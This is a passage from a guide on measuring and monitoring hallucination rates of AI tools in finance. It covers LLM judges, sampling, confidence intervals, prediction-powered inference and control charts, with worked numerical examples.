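| GPT-5 | 0.877 | 0.775 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4o | 0.691 | 0.780 | 0.733 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.905 | 0.614 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.520 | 0.958 | 0.674 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Precision would be much lower in normal use, where far fewer than half of answers contain an error. GPT-5's figures imply that it flagged about 11% of sound answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain a confabulation. At the same error rates, GPT-5 would catch 39 and flag about 103 sound answers, so only 27% of its flags would be right.

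The judges were worst at assessing refusals. GPT-5 correctly labelled 97% of faithful answers but only 62.5% of refusals, and the commercial models often marked justified refusals as errors. Larger Qwen3 models missed fewer wrong numbers and altered qualifiers than smaller ones, but they missed confused financial terms about as often.

Training a model on material like the firm's own can help more than using a larger model. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,624 labelled dialogues, with a short reason attached to each label. It labelled 89.6% of the test answers correctly, against 85.5% for GPT-5, in a task that also covered refusals. When trained without the reasons, it scored 82.2%. Similar automatic methods produced the errors in both the training and test data, so the gain might be smaller on errors that arise naturally.

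In a newer study of US filings, Chen and colleagues report that their first detector was right on 80.2% of examples and an improved version on 95.6%. These figures overstate how well the detectors work. About 89% of the examples were hallucinations, so flagging every answer would have scored about 89%, higher than the first detector. The improved version also received the correct answer along with the question and the filing, and that answer would not be available in live use.

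The first detector missed 5.3% of regulatory errors and 6.8% of wrong numbers, but 38.2% of reasoning errors. Larger departures from the correct answer tended to be harder to catch than small edits. The length of the filing had no measurable effect on detection.

For regulatory text, Guo and colleagues had two compliance experts label 200 outputs of their system. MiniCheck agreed with the experts on 91.8% of them, with a precision of 93.2% and a recall of 90.4%. Of the 16 disagreements, about ten (62%) involved confusing one provision with another, such as Article 25(1) with Article 25(2), and four (25%) involved the difference between "should" and "shall". These numbers are small, but both kinds of mistake can change what a bank has to do.

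The headline agreement with the experts is hard to interpret. MiniCheck scored 94.2% of the system's output as grounded. If a similar share of the sample was grounded, a checker that passed every output would have agreed with the experts about 94% of the time. The published precision and recall instead imply that the sample was split about evenly between grounded and ungrounded outputs, which would be surprising in a random sample from this system.

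### When the judge decides the finding

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show how much results can depend on the judge. They took 916 answers that a detector had flagged in RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked the unsupported text by hand. A language model scored every claim against the source, and another rewrote the claims that scored below 0.5. If a rewrite failed a further check, the software substituted text from the source or deleted the claim. Three open-weight judges, given the same prompt, then labelled both the original and the repaired answers.

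| Judge | Labelled as hallucinated before | Labelled as hallucinated after | Reduction (points) | Clean answers correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 65.2% | 28.38 | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 70.5% | 20.85 | 21.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 97.7% | 1.53 | 2.3% |

A developer who used Qwen as the judge would call the repair a success, but one who used Gemma would probably drop it, because Gemma flagged nearly every answer and so could show almost no improvement. Human annotators found unsupported text in 80.8% of the original answers. All three judges agreed only weakly with the annotators' labels, with a kappa of 0.317 for Qwen, 0.203 for Llama and 0.029 for Gemma.

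These are 2024 models, and the test was unusually hard. The 176 clean answers were all ones that the detector had flagged by mistake, so they probably looked more suspicious than most. The scoring also magnified small errors by the judges, because a single flagged phrase was enough to fail the whole answer. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of sound claims, each independently, will fail about 40% of sound ten-claim answers.

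The judges did rank three repair methods in the same order. Deleting unsupported claims reduced the judged rate most, by 39.19, 26.09 or 4.26 points depending on the judge. But deletion also removed over a third of the text, and Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that a system can look arbitrarily good on such a measure by deleting more. Judges that disagree about the size of an effect may still be useful for ranking versions of a tool, provided someone also tracks how much information the answers contain.

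### Choosing and validating a judge

A firm should test candidate judges on claims from its own tool, labeled by two people as described earlier. A random sample may contain too few confabulations to measure a judge's sensitivity precisely. At a claim-level rate of 5%, 400 claims include about 20 confabulations, and a judge that catches 16 of them could have a true sensitivity from about 58% to 92%. The firm can add real errors reported by pilot users. It shouldn't add errors that a candidate judge found, because that judge would then look more sensitive than it is.

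The candidate judges should include at least two model families, and preferably one that differs from the model that writes the answers. Each judge should get the same inputs in testing as in use: all the retrieved passages together, with their dates, and no answer key if the firm plans to run it on live answers. The team should adjust prompts and thresholds on one part of the labelled set and measure accuracy on the rest.

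Thresholds need to be chosen carefully because lowering one kind of error usually raises the other. In the repair study, the model that scored the claims ranked them well (AUROC 0.881), but no threshold gave both high precision and high recall.

| Flag claims with a support score below | Claims flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,050 | 0.464 | 0.789 |
| 0.50 | 2,584 | 0.401 | 0.858 |
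| 0.90 | 3,315 | 0.331 | 0.910 |

The same threshold can also send different shares of claims for repair depending on the task. At 0.50, the model sent 49.6% of question-answering claims but only 34.3% of summary claims. A firm may therefore need separate thresholds for lookups, rule questions and briefings, and should report accuracy for each task and type of error.

Overall accuracy is a poor basis for the choice. Suppose two judges label the same 400 claims, of which 40 are confabulated.

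| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulations caught, out of 40 | 34 (85%) | 24 (60%) |
| Sound claims flagged, out of 360 | 36 (10%) | 4 (1.1%) |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 95.0% |
| Apparent claim-level rate | 17.5% | 7.0% |

Judge A is slightly less accurate than software that flags nothing, which would be 90% accurate. It is still the better choice for selecting claims for human review, because it misses only six confabulations and the reviewer can dismiss the false alarms. Judge B suits a tool that blocks or deletes claims without review. Neither apparent rate matches the true 10%, so a firm that publishes a rate from either judge has to correct it using the sensitivity and specificity measured here.

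## Estimating the rate in live use from a sample

A test set gives the confabulation rate for questions a team chose and a fixed set of documents. Live users ask other questions, and the documents keep changing, so a firm has to label a sample of the tool's real answers to estimate the rate in live use.

1. **Define the population.** This might be every substantive answer the tool gave to staff from July to September, leaving out engineers' test queries and counting refusals separately. The tool must have saved the question, the date and the retrieved passages, or nobody can label the answer later.
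2. **Sample at random within strata.** The team divides the log into groups, such as lookups, rule questions and briefings, and draws answers at random from each. User complaints and a judge's flags help to find errors, but a rate based on them describes only the answers that someone or something already suspected.
3. **Label the answers** by the same procedure as for a test set.
4. **Weight the results.** Each group's rate counts in proportion to the group's share of all answers.
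5. **Report an interval.** A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples.

Suppose the tool gave 20,000 answers in the quarter and the team labels 500 of them.

| Group | Answers | Share of all answers | Labelled | Confabulated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 14,000 | 70% | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| Rule questions | 5,000 | 25% | 150 | 12 | 8% |
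| Briefings | 1,000 | 5% | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The raw rate is 37 out of 500, or 7.4%. That is too high for live use because briefings, which have a 20% rate, make up a fifth of the sample but only a twentieth of live answers. Weighting the rate for each type of answer by its share of live answers gives 0.70 × 2% + 0.25 × 8% + 0.05 × 20% = 4.4%.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the variance of such an estimate. In slightly simplified form it is

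variance = Σ W² × (1 − n/N) × r(1 − r)/n

where W is a group's share of all answers, N its number of answers, n the number labelled and r its rate. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance, here about 1.7 points, so the interval runs from 2.7% to 6.1%.

How a team divides its labels between groups can greatly affect the error of its estimate. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits with 200 labels. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels, but 2.46 points when each group got labels in proportion to its size. Equal allocation did worse because most answers fell into a few large groups, which it sampled too thinly. The best possible allocation, which also gives more labels to groups with more varied results, only reduced the error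 to 2.41 points. A firm should therefore start with proportional allocation and add labels to a small group only if it wants a separate rate for that group, as with the briefings here.

Choi and colleagues used the stated confidence only to group answers, so it did no harm that it was often badly wrong. A firm can likewise group answers by whether a judge flagged them, provided it also samples the unflagged answers.

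### How many answers to label

For a simple random sample, the number of answers needed for a margin of error d is about

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) ÷ d²

With an expected rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0004, or about 456. Halving the margin to one point requires four times as many labels, about 1,825. The team has to guess the rate in advance, and if the guess is too low, the sample will be too small. At a true rate of 10%, a two-point margin requires about 864 labels. If the tool gave only 2,000 answers in the period, about 370 labels would be enough at a 5% rate, because the sample would cover almost a fifth of the answers.

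The usual interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method, which relies on the central limit theorem and works well for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that it fails with fewer than a few hundred data points, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. If one of 50 answers is confabulated, for example, the usual interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval is

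[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the same sample, the Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 10.5%. With 23 confabulated answers out of 456, the two methods give similar ranges, 3.0% to 7.1% and, for Wilson, 3.4% to 7.5%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results in small samples, and warns against the bootstrap (recalculating the estimate on many random redraws of the data) for samples under 100. For stratified samples like the one above, the variance formula is adequate if each group has a reasonable number of errors.

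Finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance that 300 randomly drawn answers contain no errors is (1 − r)^300. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 1%, so an error-free sample of 300 rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. For any large sample with no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives this approximate upper limit, which statisticians call the rule of three.

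The rule matters most for critical errors, which may be rare. To show that fewer than one answer in 1,000 contains a critical error, a team would need to check about 3,000 answers and find none. Much rarer failures are hard to count. In one test of a fine-tuned model, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found eight failures in 100,000 outputs.

### Why 4,000 claims are not 4,000 observations

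A team draws 100 briefings at random and labels all 40 claims in each, for a total of 4,000 labels. If 40 claims are confabulated, the claim-level rate is 1%, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points. This margin is too small because the formula treats claims as independent, but confabulated claims cluster within briefings.

Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error. To calculate it, the team subtracts the average rate from each claim's score (1 if confabulated, 0 if not) and adds up the results within each answer. It then squares these totals, adds the squares together, takes the square root of the sum and divides by the number of claims. The result depends on how the 40 confabulated claims are spread across answers.

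| Where the 40 bad claims fall | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| Treated as independent | 0.31 |
| Two in each of 20 answers | 0.39 |
| Ten in each of four answers | 0.96 |

In the last case, the 4,000 claims provide only about as much information as 410 independent ones. Even the wider margin is rough, because it depends on four bad answers.

Effects of this size occur in practice. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error for Anthropic's models. On RACE-H, another reading test, it added only 10%. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of models playing strategic games, resampled whole groups of related trials instead of single trials, and its intervals became about four times as wide for a typical model. So the number of answers limits the precision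 of a claim-level rate more than the number of claims does. A team with time to label 1,000 claims will usually learn more from ten randomly chosen claims in each of 100 briefings than from every claim in 25 briefings.

Errors can also be correlated across answers. If 50 people ask about Northmere's minimum while the index holds the superseded Rule 4.1, all 50 may get 9.0%. A random sample of answers still gives a valid confidence interval for that quarter's rate, because every answer had a known chance of selection. The interval is a less reliable guide to the next quarter's rate, because people will ask about other things.

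### Why a judge's flag rate misleads

A judge can read all 20,000 answers, but when confabulation is rare, most of the answers it flags are false alarms, so the share it flags is a poor estimate of the true rate. On the balanced test by Cho and colleagues, GPT-5 caught 77.5% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged about 44 of the 404 sound answers, a specificity of about 0.89. The next table applies these error rates to tools with different true confabulation rates.

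| True rate | Share of answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.9% | 0% |
| 1% | 11.6% | 7% |
| 5% | 14.2% | 27% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 44% |
| 20% | 24.2% | 64% |
| 50% | 44.2% | 88% |

At a true rate of 5%, the flag rate is 14.2%, nearly three times too high. If better search halved the true rate to 2.5%, the flag rate would fall only to 12.6%, which would hide most of the improvement. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that this bias changes direction at a point set by the judge's two error rates. For this judge, the flag rate is too high when the true rate is below about 33% and too low when it is above that.

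Raw flags can also mislead when comparing two versions of a tool, even if the judge agrees closely with human labels. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a test using flags from a judge with a kappa of 0.81 found a statistically significant difference between two equal groups about 37% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

Some false alarms are easy to remove. In a separate run where GPT-5 had to label the type of error, it again wrongly flagged 44 sound answers and labeled 29 of them false refusals. Those 29 were probably justified abstentions. If a firm set refusals aside before using the judge, the share of sound answers wrongly flagged might fall from 11% to roughly 4%.

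### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's flags come from two sources, the confabulated answers it catches and the sound answers it flags by mistake. If θ is the true rate, the flag rate is

flag rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the judge above, the formula gives (0.1423 + 0.891 − 1) ÷ (0.775 + 0.891 − 1) = 0.0333 ÷ 0.666 = 5%, which is the true rate. It is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it for medical screening tests in 1978.

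The example recovers the true rate exactly because it uses the true sensitivity and specificity. A firm has to estimate both from labelled answers, and at low rates a small error in specificity can change the estimate a lot. With the same flag rate, a specificity of 0.87 would give an estimate of 1.9%, and one of 0.91 would give 7.6%. If the flag rate is below the assumed false-alarm rate, the estimate is negative.

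Sensitivity matters less here, and it is hard to measure because random samples contain few confabulations. It also depends on the kind of errors in the test. In Cho and colleagues' data, GPT-5's average sensitivity across the five error types was 0.85 on errors planted by GPT-4o and 0.70 on errors planted by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the example, those values would give estimates of 4.5% and 5.6%.

The interval for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in the observed rate, the judge's sensitivity and its specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to do this. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs with known labels, the judge's sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity 91/94. The researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time redrawing papers at random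 and drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity from their likely ranges. Redrawing whole papers also accounted for the clustering of comments within papers. The method still assumed that the judge was equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs.

That assumption is risky when a firm compares two versions of its tool. Suppose both versions have a true rate of 5%, but the second writes longer answers and the judge's specificity on them falls to 0.86. The judge will flag 17.2% of the second version's answers. If the firm corrects that figure with the first version's specificity, it will estimate a rate of 9.4% and probably reject a version that is just as good.

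Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real tests. The denominator of the formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on this measure when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same calibration for both models led to a confident result in favour of the less accurate one. Fiedler advises measuring the judge separately on each model's answers before relying on a shared calibration.

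### Combining many judge labels with a few human ones

The correction uses human labels only to measure the judge's accuracy, but if the labels come from a random sample of live answers, they can also be used to estimate the confabulation rate directly. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for machine-learning predictions in general, known as PPI, that uses the labels for both purposes. Its simplest version takes the judge's flag rate on the unlabelled answers and subtracts the amount by which the judge's flag rate on the labelled answers exceeds the rate found by the human labellers.

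Suppose a tool gave 10,500 answers and a judge checked them all. People labelled a random 500 and found 27 confabulations, or 5.4%. The judge had flagged 75 of the same 500, or 15.0%, including 21 of the 27 confabulations. It flagged 14.23% of the other 10,000. In the labelled sample, the judge overstated the rate by 15.0 − 5.4 = 9.6 points. Plain PPI subtracts this from the judge's rate on the other answers, which gives 14.2 − 9.6 = 4.6%.

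A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human rate + λ × (flag rate on unlabelled answers − flag rate on labelled answers)

In the example, the judge flagged slightly more of the labelled sample than of the rest, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many confabulated answers. The weight λ sets how much of that difference to subtract from the sample's confabulation rate. At λ = 0 the judge has no effect on the estimate, and λ = 1 gives plain PPI. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weight for yes-or-no labels. It is the difference between the share of flagged answers that are confabulated (21 of 75) and the share of unflagged answers that are (6 of 425), multiplied by the unlabelled share of all answers (10,000 of 10,500). The result is about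 0.25, so the estimate is 5.4 − 0.25 × 0.77, or 5.2%.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flag rate | 14.2% | 0.7 |
| Human labels alone | 5.4% | 2.0 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 4.2% | 4.4 |
| Plain PPI | 4.6% | 3.0 |
| PPI++ | 5.2% | 1.8 |

The raw flag rate has the smallest margin of error but is by far the furthest from the true rate. Two of the three methods that use the judge do worse than using the human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, unless the judge is perfect, PPI++ has the smallest variance of the three in large samples and the sensitivity and specificity correction has the largest. In their test on human preferences between chatbots, with about 40 to 50 human labels per comparison, the correction's intervals were roughly three times as wide as those of PPI++.

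Even PPI++ gains little here. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that a combined sample is worth:

effective labels = n ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

Here n is the number of human labels, N is the total number of answers, and ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. GPT-5's figures on Cho and colleagues' half-and-half test imply a ρ² of 0.45, which meets that recommendation. At a true rate of 5%, the same sensitivity and specificity give a ρ² of only 0.17, because false alarms far outnumber correct flags. A judge that does well on a balanced test can therefore be nearly useless for estimating a low rate in live use.

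Specificity makes the largest difference. The table compares this judge with the two hypothetical judges from the discussion of choosing a judge. All three cases assume a true rate of 5%, 500 human labels and 10,000 other answers.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | ρ² | Effective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on Cho and colleagues' test | 77.5% | 89.1% | 0.17 | about 600 |
| Judge A | 85% | 90% | 0.23 | about 640 |
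| Judge B | 60% | 98.9% | 0.42 | about 840 |

Judge B misses two confabulations in five, yet it is the best of the three for this purpose.

Choi and colleagues' results also suggest expecting only a small saving from a model judge. They had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which made 56 pairs of judge and answering model, and used the sensitivity and specificity correction. Even with unlimited free judgments, the judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairs, and in none on a harder test with images. PPI++ would have done somewhat better, but a firm should work out the likely saving before it builds the software.

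### What prediction-powered inference assumes

PPI makes no assumptions about how the judge works. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight even when the judge is biased. Its demands fall on the human labels instead:

- **People must label a random sample of the same answers.** If they label the answers that look suspicious, the human rate will be too high and the judge's overstatement will look too small.
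- **Nobody may tune the judge on those answers.** Arawjo warns that even informal changes to the prompt after looking at disagreements make the judge seem more accurate on the labelled answers than on the rest.
- **The human labels must be right.** PPI treats them as the truth, so if both labellers rely on the superseded Rule 4.1, the estimate will miss the error.
- **There must be enough of them.** Arawjo suggests at least 30, but at a 5% rate, 30 answers would contain one or two confabulations. Several hundred is more realistic here.

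A firm may want to reuse last quarter's labels to save money, but this breaks the first condition and can cause a large error in the estimate. Suppose the true rate in the example doubles to 10.8% while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The flag rate rises to 18.6%. With the old labels, PPI++ gives 6.3% because it still starts from the old human rate, while the sensitivity and specificity correction gives the correct 10.8%. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction because it still works when the confabulation rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay constant.

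The choice of method therefore depends on whether the firm can label a fresh random sample each period. If it can, PPI++ is more precise and safer, because a change in the judge's accuracy can't bias it. If it can't, the correction is the better choice, but it assumes that the judge's accuracy stays constant, which Fiedler's tests and the two GPT-5 sensitivities above give reason to doubt. A small fresh sample would at least show whether the judge's specificity has changed.

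### A field test of a deployed financial service

Cho and colleagues estimated a hallucination rate from an internal field test of the live Korean service that supplied their examples. Human assessors reviewed 2,265 answers and marked 960 as errors. Experts inspected 434 of these in detail and confirmed 224, or 51.6%, as hallucinations. Cho and colleagues applied that share to all 960 errors, which gives about 495 hallucinations, or 21.9% of the 2,265 answers.

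They give no interval. If the 434 were a random sample of the 960, the margin of error is about 1.5 points, which gives a range of 20.4% to 23.4%. That range applies only to the 2,265 answers in the test. If those answers were a random sample of everything the service produced, the range for all of its output is wider, at 19.6% to 24.1%.

These ranges depend on two assumptions that can't be checked with sampling theory. One is that the 1,305 answers the assessors did not mark contained no hallucinations, though nobody reports having inspected any of them. If 5% of them contained hallucinations, that would add about 65 hallucinations and raise the rate to 24.8%. Choi and colleagues call this problem verification bias, which arises whenever the decision to check an answer depends on how suspicious it looks.

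The other assumption is that the 434 marked answers the experts inspected resembled the 526 they did not. Cho and colleagues do not explain how the 434 were chosen. If the experts began with the answers most likely to be hallucinations, the share of hallucinations among the rest would be lower. Choi and colleagues also show how to calculate the lowest and highest rates that the labels alone allow, by assuming first that every unchecked answer was sound and then that every one was bad. The last two rows below apply their method.

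| Assumption about the unchecked answers | Rate |
|---|---|
| Unmarked answers all sound, and the other marked answers like the inspected ones | 21.9% |
| As above, but 5% of unmarked answers bad | 24.8% |
| Unmarked answers all sound, and the other marked answers half as likely to be bad | 15.9% |
| Every unchecked answer sound | 9.9% |
| Every unchecked answer bad | 90.7% |

The last row is a very implausible estimate of the service's real rate, which is probably much closer to 21.9%. But that judgment relies on the assessors' competence, which the study did not measure.

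The estimate also depends on what counts as confabulation. The 224 cases include 11 false refusals and 21 irrelevant answers, which don't count here, and excluding them lowers the estimate to 18.8%. The assessors also marked answers based on outdated documents. If the experts did not count these as hallucinations, the figure leaves out errors like Northmere's superseded minimum. The assessors also marked mishandled prompt attacks, which are attempts to trick the service into misbehaving, so some of the questions may have been harsher than those ordinary customers ask.

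The experts could have settled the largest doubt with a little more work, by also inspecting a random 300 of the 1,305 unmarked answers. If they had found no hallucinations, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on the hallucination rate in that group at about 1%, so the unmarked answers could have added at most about 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate.

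## Tracking the rate over time and acting on it

A labelled sample of live answers gives the confabulation rate for one period. The rate can soon change because vendors replace models, regulators amend rules and staff find new uses for a tool. A firm therefore has to keep measuring it and should decide in advance what to do if it rises.

### A small set of measures

Seven measures cover most of what a firm needs to follow.

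| Measure | Formula | Source of data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level rate, by severity | Answers with a confabulated claim of that severity ÷ answers labelled | Weekly random sample, labelled by people | It moves with the mix of questions, even if no type of answer gets worse. |
| Unsupported-citation rate | Citations that don't support their claim ÷ citations checked | Citation check on the same sample | It can fall because the tool cites less, and a superseded rule passes the check. |
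| False refusal rate | Refusals ÷ questions the sources can answer | Answerable test questions | Live users may ask things the test questions don't cover. |
| False acceptance rate | Answers given ÷ questions the sources can't answer | Unanswerable test questions | A tool that refuses everything scores a perfect zero. |
| Retrieval miss rate | Questions where the search missed a governing passage ÷ questions with recorded passages | Test questions | The recorded passages go out of date when rules change. |
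| User correction rate | Answers that users corrected ÷ answers given | Feedback button, help desk | Users only correct the errors they notice. |
| Expert override rate | Outputs that reviewers changed or rejected ÷ outputs reviewed | Review log | It falls when reviewers check less. |

The response-level rate comes closest to what users experience, so it should come first in any report to management. The other measures mostly help explain why it changed.

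Trends in user corrections are hard to interpret. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a workshop participant who warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. A fall in corrections could mean that the tool has improved, that users have stopped using the feedback button, or that they have started to trust wrong answers.

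### What moves the rate

The most obvious cause of a change in the confabulation rate is a new model. A vendor may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. A firm's own engineers can also change the rate by editing the prompt or the search settings.

New documents can also raise the rate. During a trial of Guo and colleagues' compliance system, an amendment to Basel III introduced nested conditions that the training data had barely covered. The system's confidence on the affected documents averaged 0.62, compared with 0.84 overall. An alarm set at two standard deviations below the rolling average detected the drop within six hours, and the team retrained the system within 48 hours. The trial had three such episodes in four months. This kind of alarm suits documents with an unfamiliar structure, but it would probably miss a change like the one in Northmere's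 Rule 4.1, where 8.0% became 8.5% and the wording stayed the same.

The overall rate can rise when people ask for different things, even if the tool stays the same. In the earlier example of live use, the tool confabulated in 2% of lookups, 8% of answers to rule questions and 20% of briefings, or 4.4% of all answers. If briefings grew from 5% to 15% of answers and lookups shrank from 70% to 60%, the overall rate would rise to 6.2%, even with the same rate for each type.

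### Fixed questions that separate the causes

A team can distinguish these causes by asking the tool a fixed set of questions, such as the 300 in the specimen test plan, every week. The team runs the questions once on a frozen copy of the documents and once on the live collection, then compares both results with the sample of live answers.

| Fixed questions, frozen documents | Fixed questions, live documents | Live sample | Likely cause |
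|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | Worse | New model, prompt or search settings |
| Same | Worse | Worse | New, changed or missing documents |
| Same | Same | Worse | Different questions from users |

The answer key for the live run needs updating as the facts change. For example, the right answer to a fixed question about Northmere's current minimum changed from 9.0% to 9.5% on 1 April. If nobody updated the key that day, the team would mark the correct answer wrong and the outdated one right. In the frozen run, the question should specify a date so that its answer never changes.

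Repeating the same questions also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the tool gets 15 of the 300 wrong before a model update and 27 wrong after it. If these were two separate sets of questions, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Because the questions are the same, the team can also see which answers changed. If the update corrected five answers and made 17 others wrong, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

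A fixed set of questions becomes less useful as engineers learn what is in it and users move on to other subjects. The team can add new questions each quarter, but it should report their results separately at first so that the old series remains comparable.

### A control chart and its limits

A control chart helps a team to tell real changes from chance. The team plots each week's rate and investigates when it passes a limit, usually three standard errors above the baseline:

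limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a baseline p of 5% and a sample n of 200 answers a week, the standard error is 1.54 percentage points and the limit is about 9.6%. The team therefore investigates when it finds 20 or more confabulated answers in a week's sample. If the true rate stays at 5%, that will happen by chance about once in 375 weeks.

A limit that produces so few false alarms is slow to detect a real increase. If the true rate doubles to 10%, the sample will contain 20 confabulated answers on average, and the count will reach the limit in about 53% of weeks. There is a 10% chance that three weeks will pass without an alarm.

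A larger sample brings the limit closer to the baseline. With 500 answers a week, the limit falls to 7.9%, and if the confabulation rate doubles, the chart shows it in about 94% of weeks. The extra labelling may cost more than a firm wants to spend.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, makes better use of 200 answers by combining evidence across weeks. One suitable version for this baseline subtracts 13 from each week's count of confabulated answers and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. The team investigates when the total reaches nine. Weekly counts of 14, 17, 15 and 18 would not set off the ordinary chart, but they would bring the running total to 1, 5, 7 and 12, so the team would investigate in the fourth week.

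| Method | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to catch a rise to 7.5% | Average weeks to catch a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly limit, 200 answers | about 375 | 8.6 | 1.9 |
| Weekly limit, 500 answers | about 370 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Cumulative sum, 200 answers | about 490 | 4.9 | 1.9 |

The cumulative sum catches a doubling of the rate no faster than the weekly limit does, but it takes a little over half as long to catch the smaller rise. A team can easily run both on the same labels.

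All these figures assume that the team knows the baseline rate. If the true rate was 7% from the start, the weekly chart would raise an alarm about every 14 weeks even though nothing had changed. The figures also assume independent errors, so a week of questions about one superseded rule can set off an alarm, though that alarm is still useful. Each week's sample should have the same mix of question types, because changes in the mix can shift the measured rate.

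A judge's flags can provide an earlier warning because the judge checks every answer. If the judge had GPT-5's error rates from Cho and colleagues' test, a doubling of the confabulation rate from 5% to 10% would raise the flag rate from 14.2% to 17.6%. With 1,500 answers a week, the flag rate would then pass a three-standard-error limit in nearly three quarters of weeks. When it did, the team would need people to label a fresh sample, because longer answers may have caused the extra flags.

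### Four months alongside a manual process

Guo and colleagues give a rare account of such measures in practice, though they report on their own system. From October 2025 to January 2026, a financial institution ran ComplianceNLP alongside its existing manual process. The system processed 9,847 regulatory updates and flagged 1,243 possible gaps, places where the institution's policies fell short of a rule. Analysts confirmed 1,127 of them, a precision of 90.7%. The manual process found 47 gaps that the system had missed, so the estimated recall is 1,127 ÷ (1,127 + 47), or 96.0%.

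These figures measure how well the system finds gaps, and a wrong flag doesn't always involve a confabulation. But the way recall was estimated matters for any tool that a firm compares with its own staff, because the calculation leaves out every gap that both the system and the manual process missed.

If the system and the manual process missed gaps independently, very few gaps would have escaped both. Analysts confirmed 24 gaps that the manual process had not yet flagged, which suggests that the manual process had caught 1,103 of the system's 1,127, or 98%. At that rate, it would have overlooked only about one of the gaps that the system missed. Guo and colleagues make a similar calculation with more cautious assumptions. If the manual process catches only 90% of gaps, their estimate of the system's recall falls to 95.6%.

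The two processes may not miss gaps independently, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly half of the 47 known misses came from chains of Basel III amendments, and another 14 were implied duties in MiFID II, the EU's rules for investment markets. Tired people overlook these things too. If both processes had missed 50 further gaps, the system's recall would be 92%, and with 200 it would be 82%. The trial's data don't rule out either number. A firm could learn more by having outside experts search a random sample of updates without seeing either set of results.

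The average also hides the consequences. Three of the 47 known misses were critical and 11 were major.

### Reviewers who stop checking

In the first two weeks of the trial, 34% of the 12 analysts, or about four people, accepted the system's outputs without checking them independently. The institution then began showing confidence scores on every output and ran weekly exercises in which analysts reviewed outputs containing deliberate errors. By the third month, the share had fallen to 12%, or one or two people. There was no comparison group, so the exercises may not account for the entire drop.

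Over the same four months, the share of outputs that analysts fully re-verified fell from 78% to 23%. Guo and colleagues present this as growing trust, and report that the remaining checks focused on severe findings and findings that spanned several sets of rules. The override rate also fell, from 11.4% to 6.1%, while monthly precision rose from 88.2% to 92.4%.

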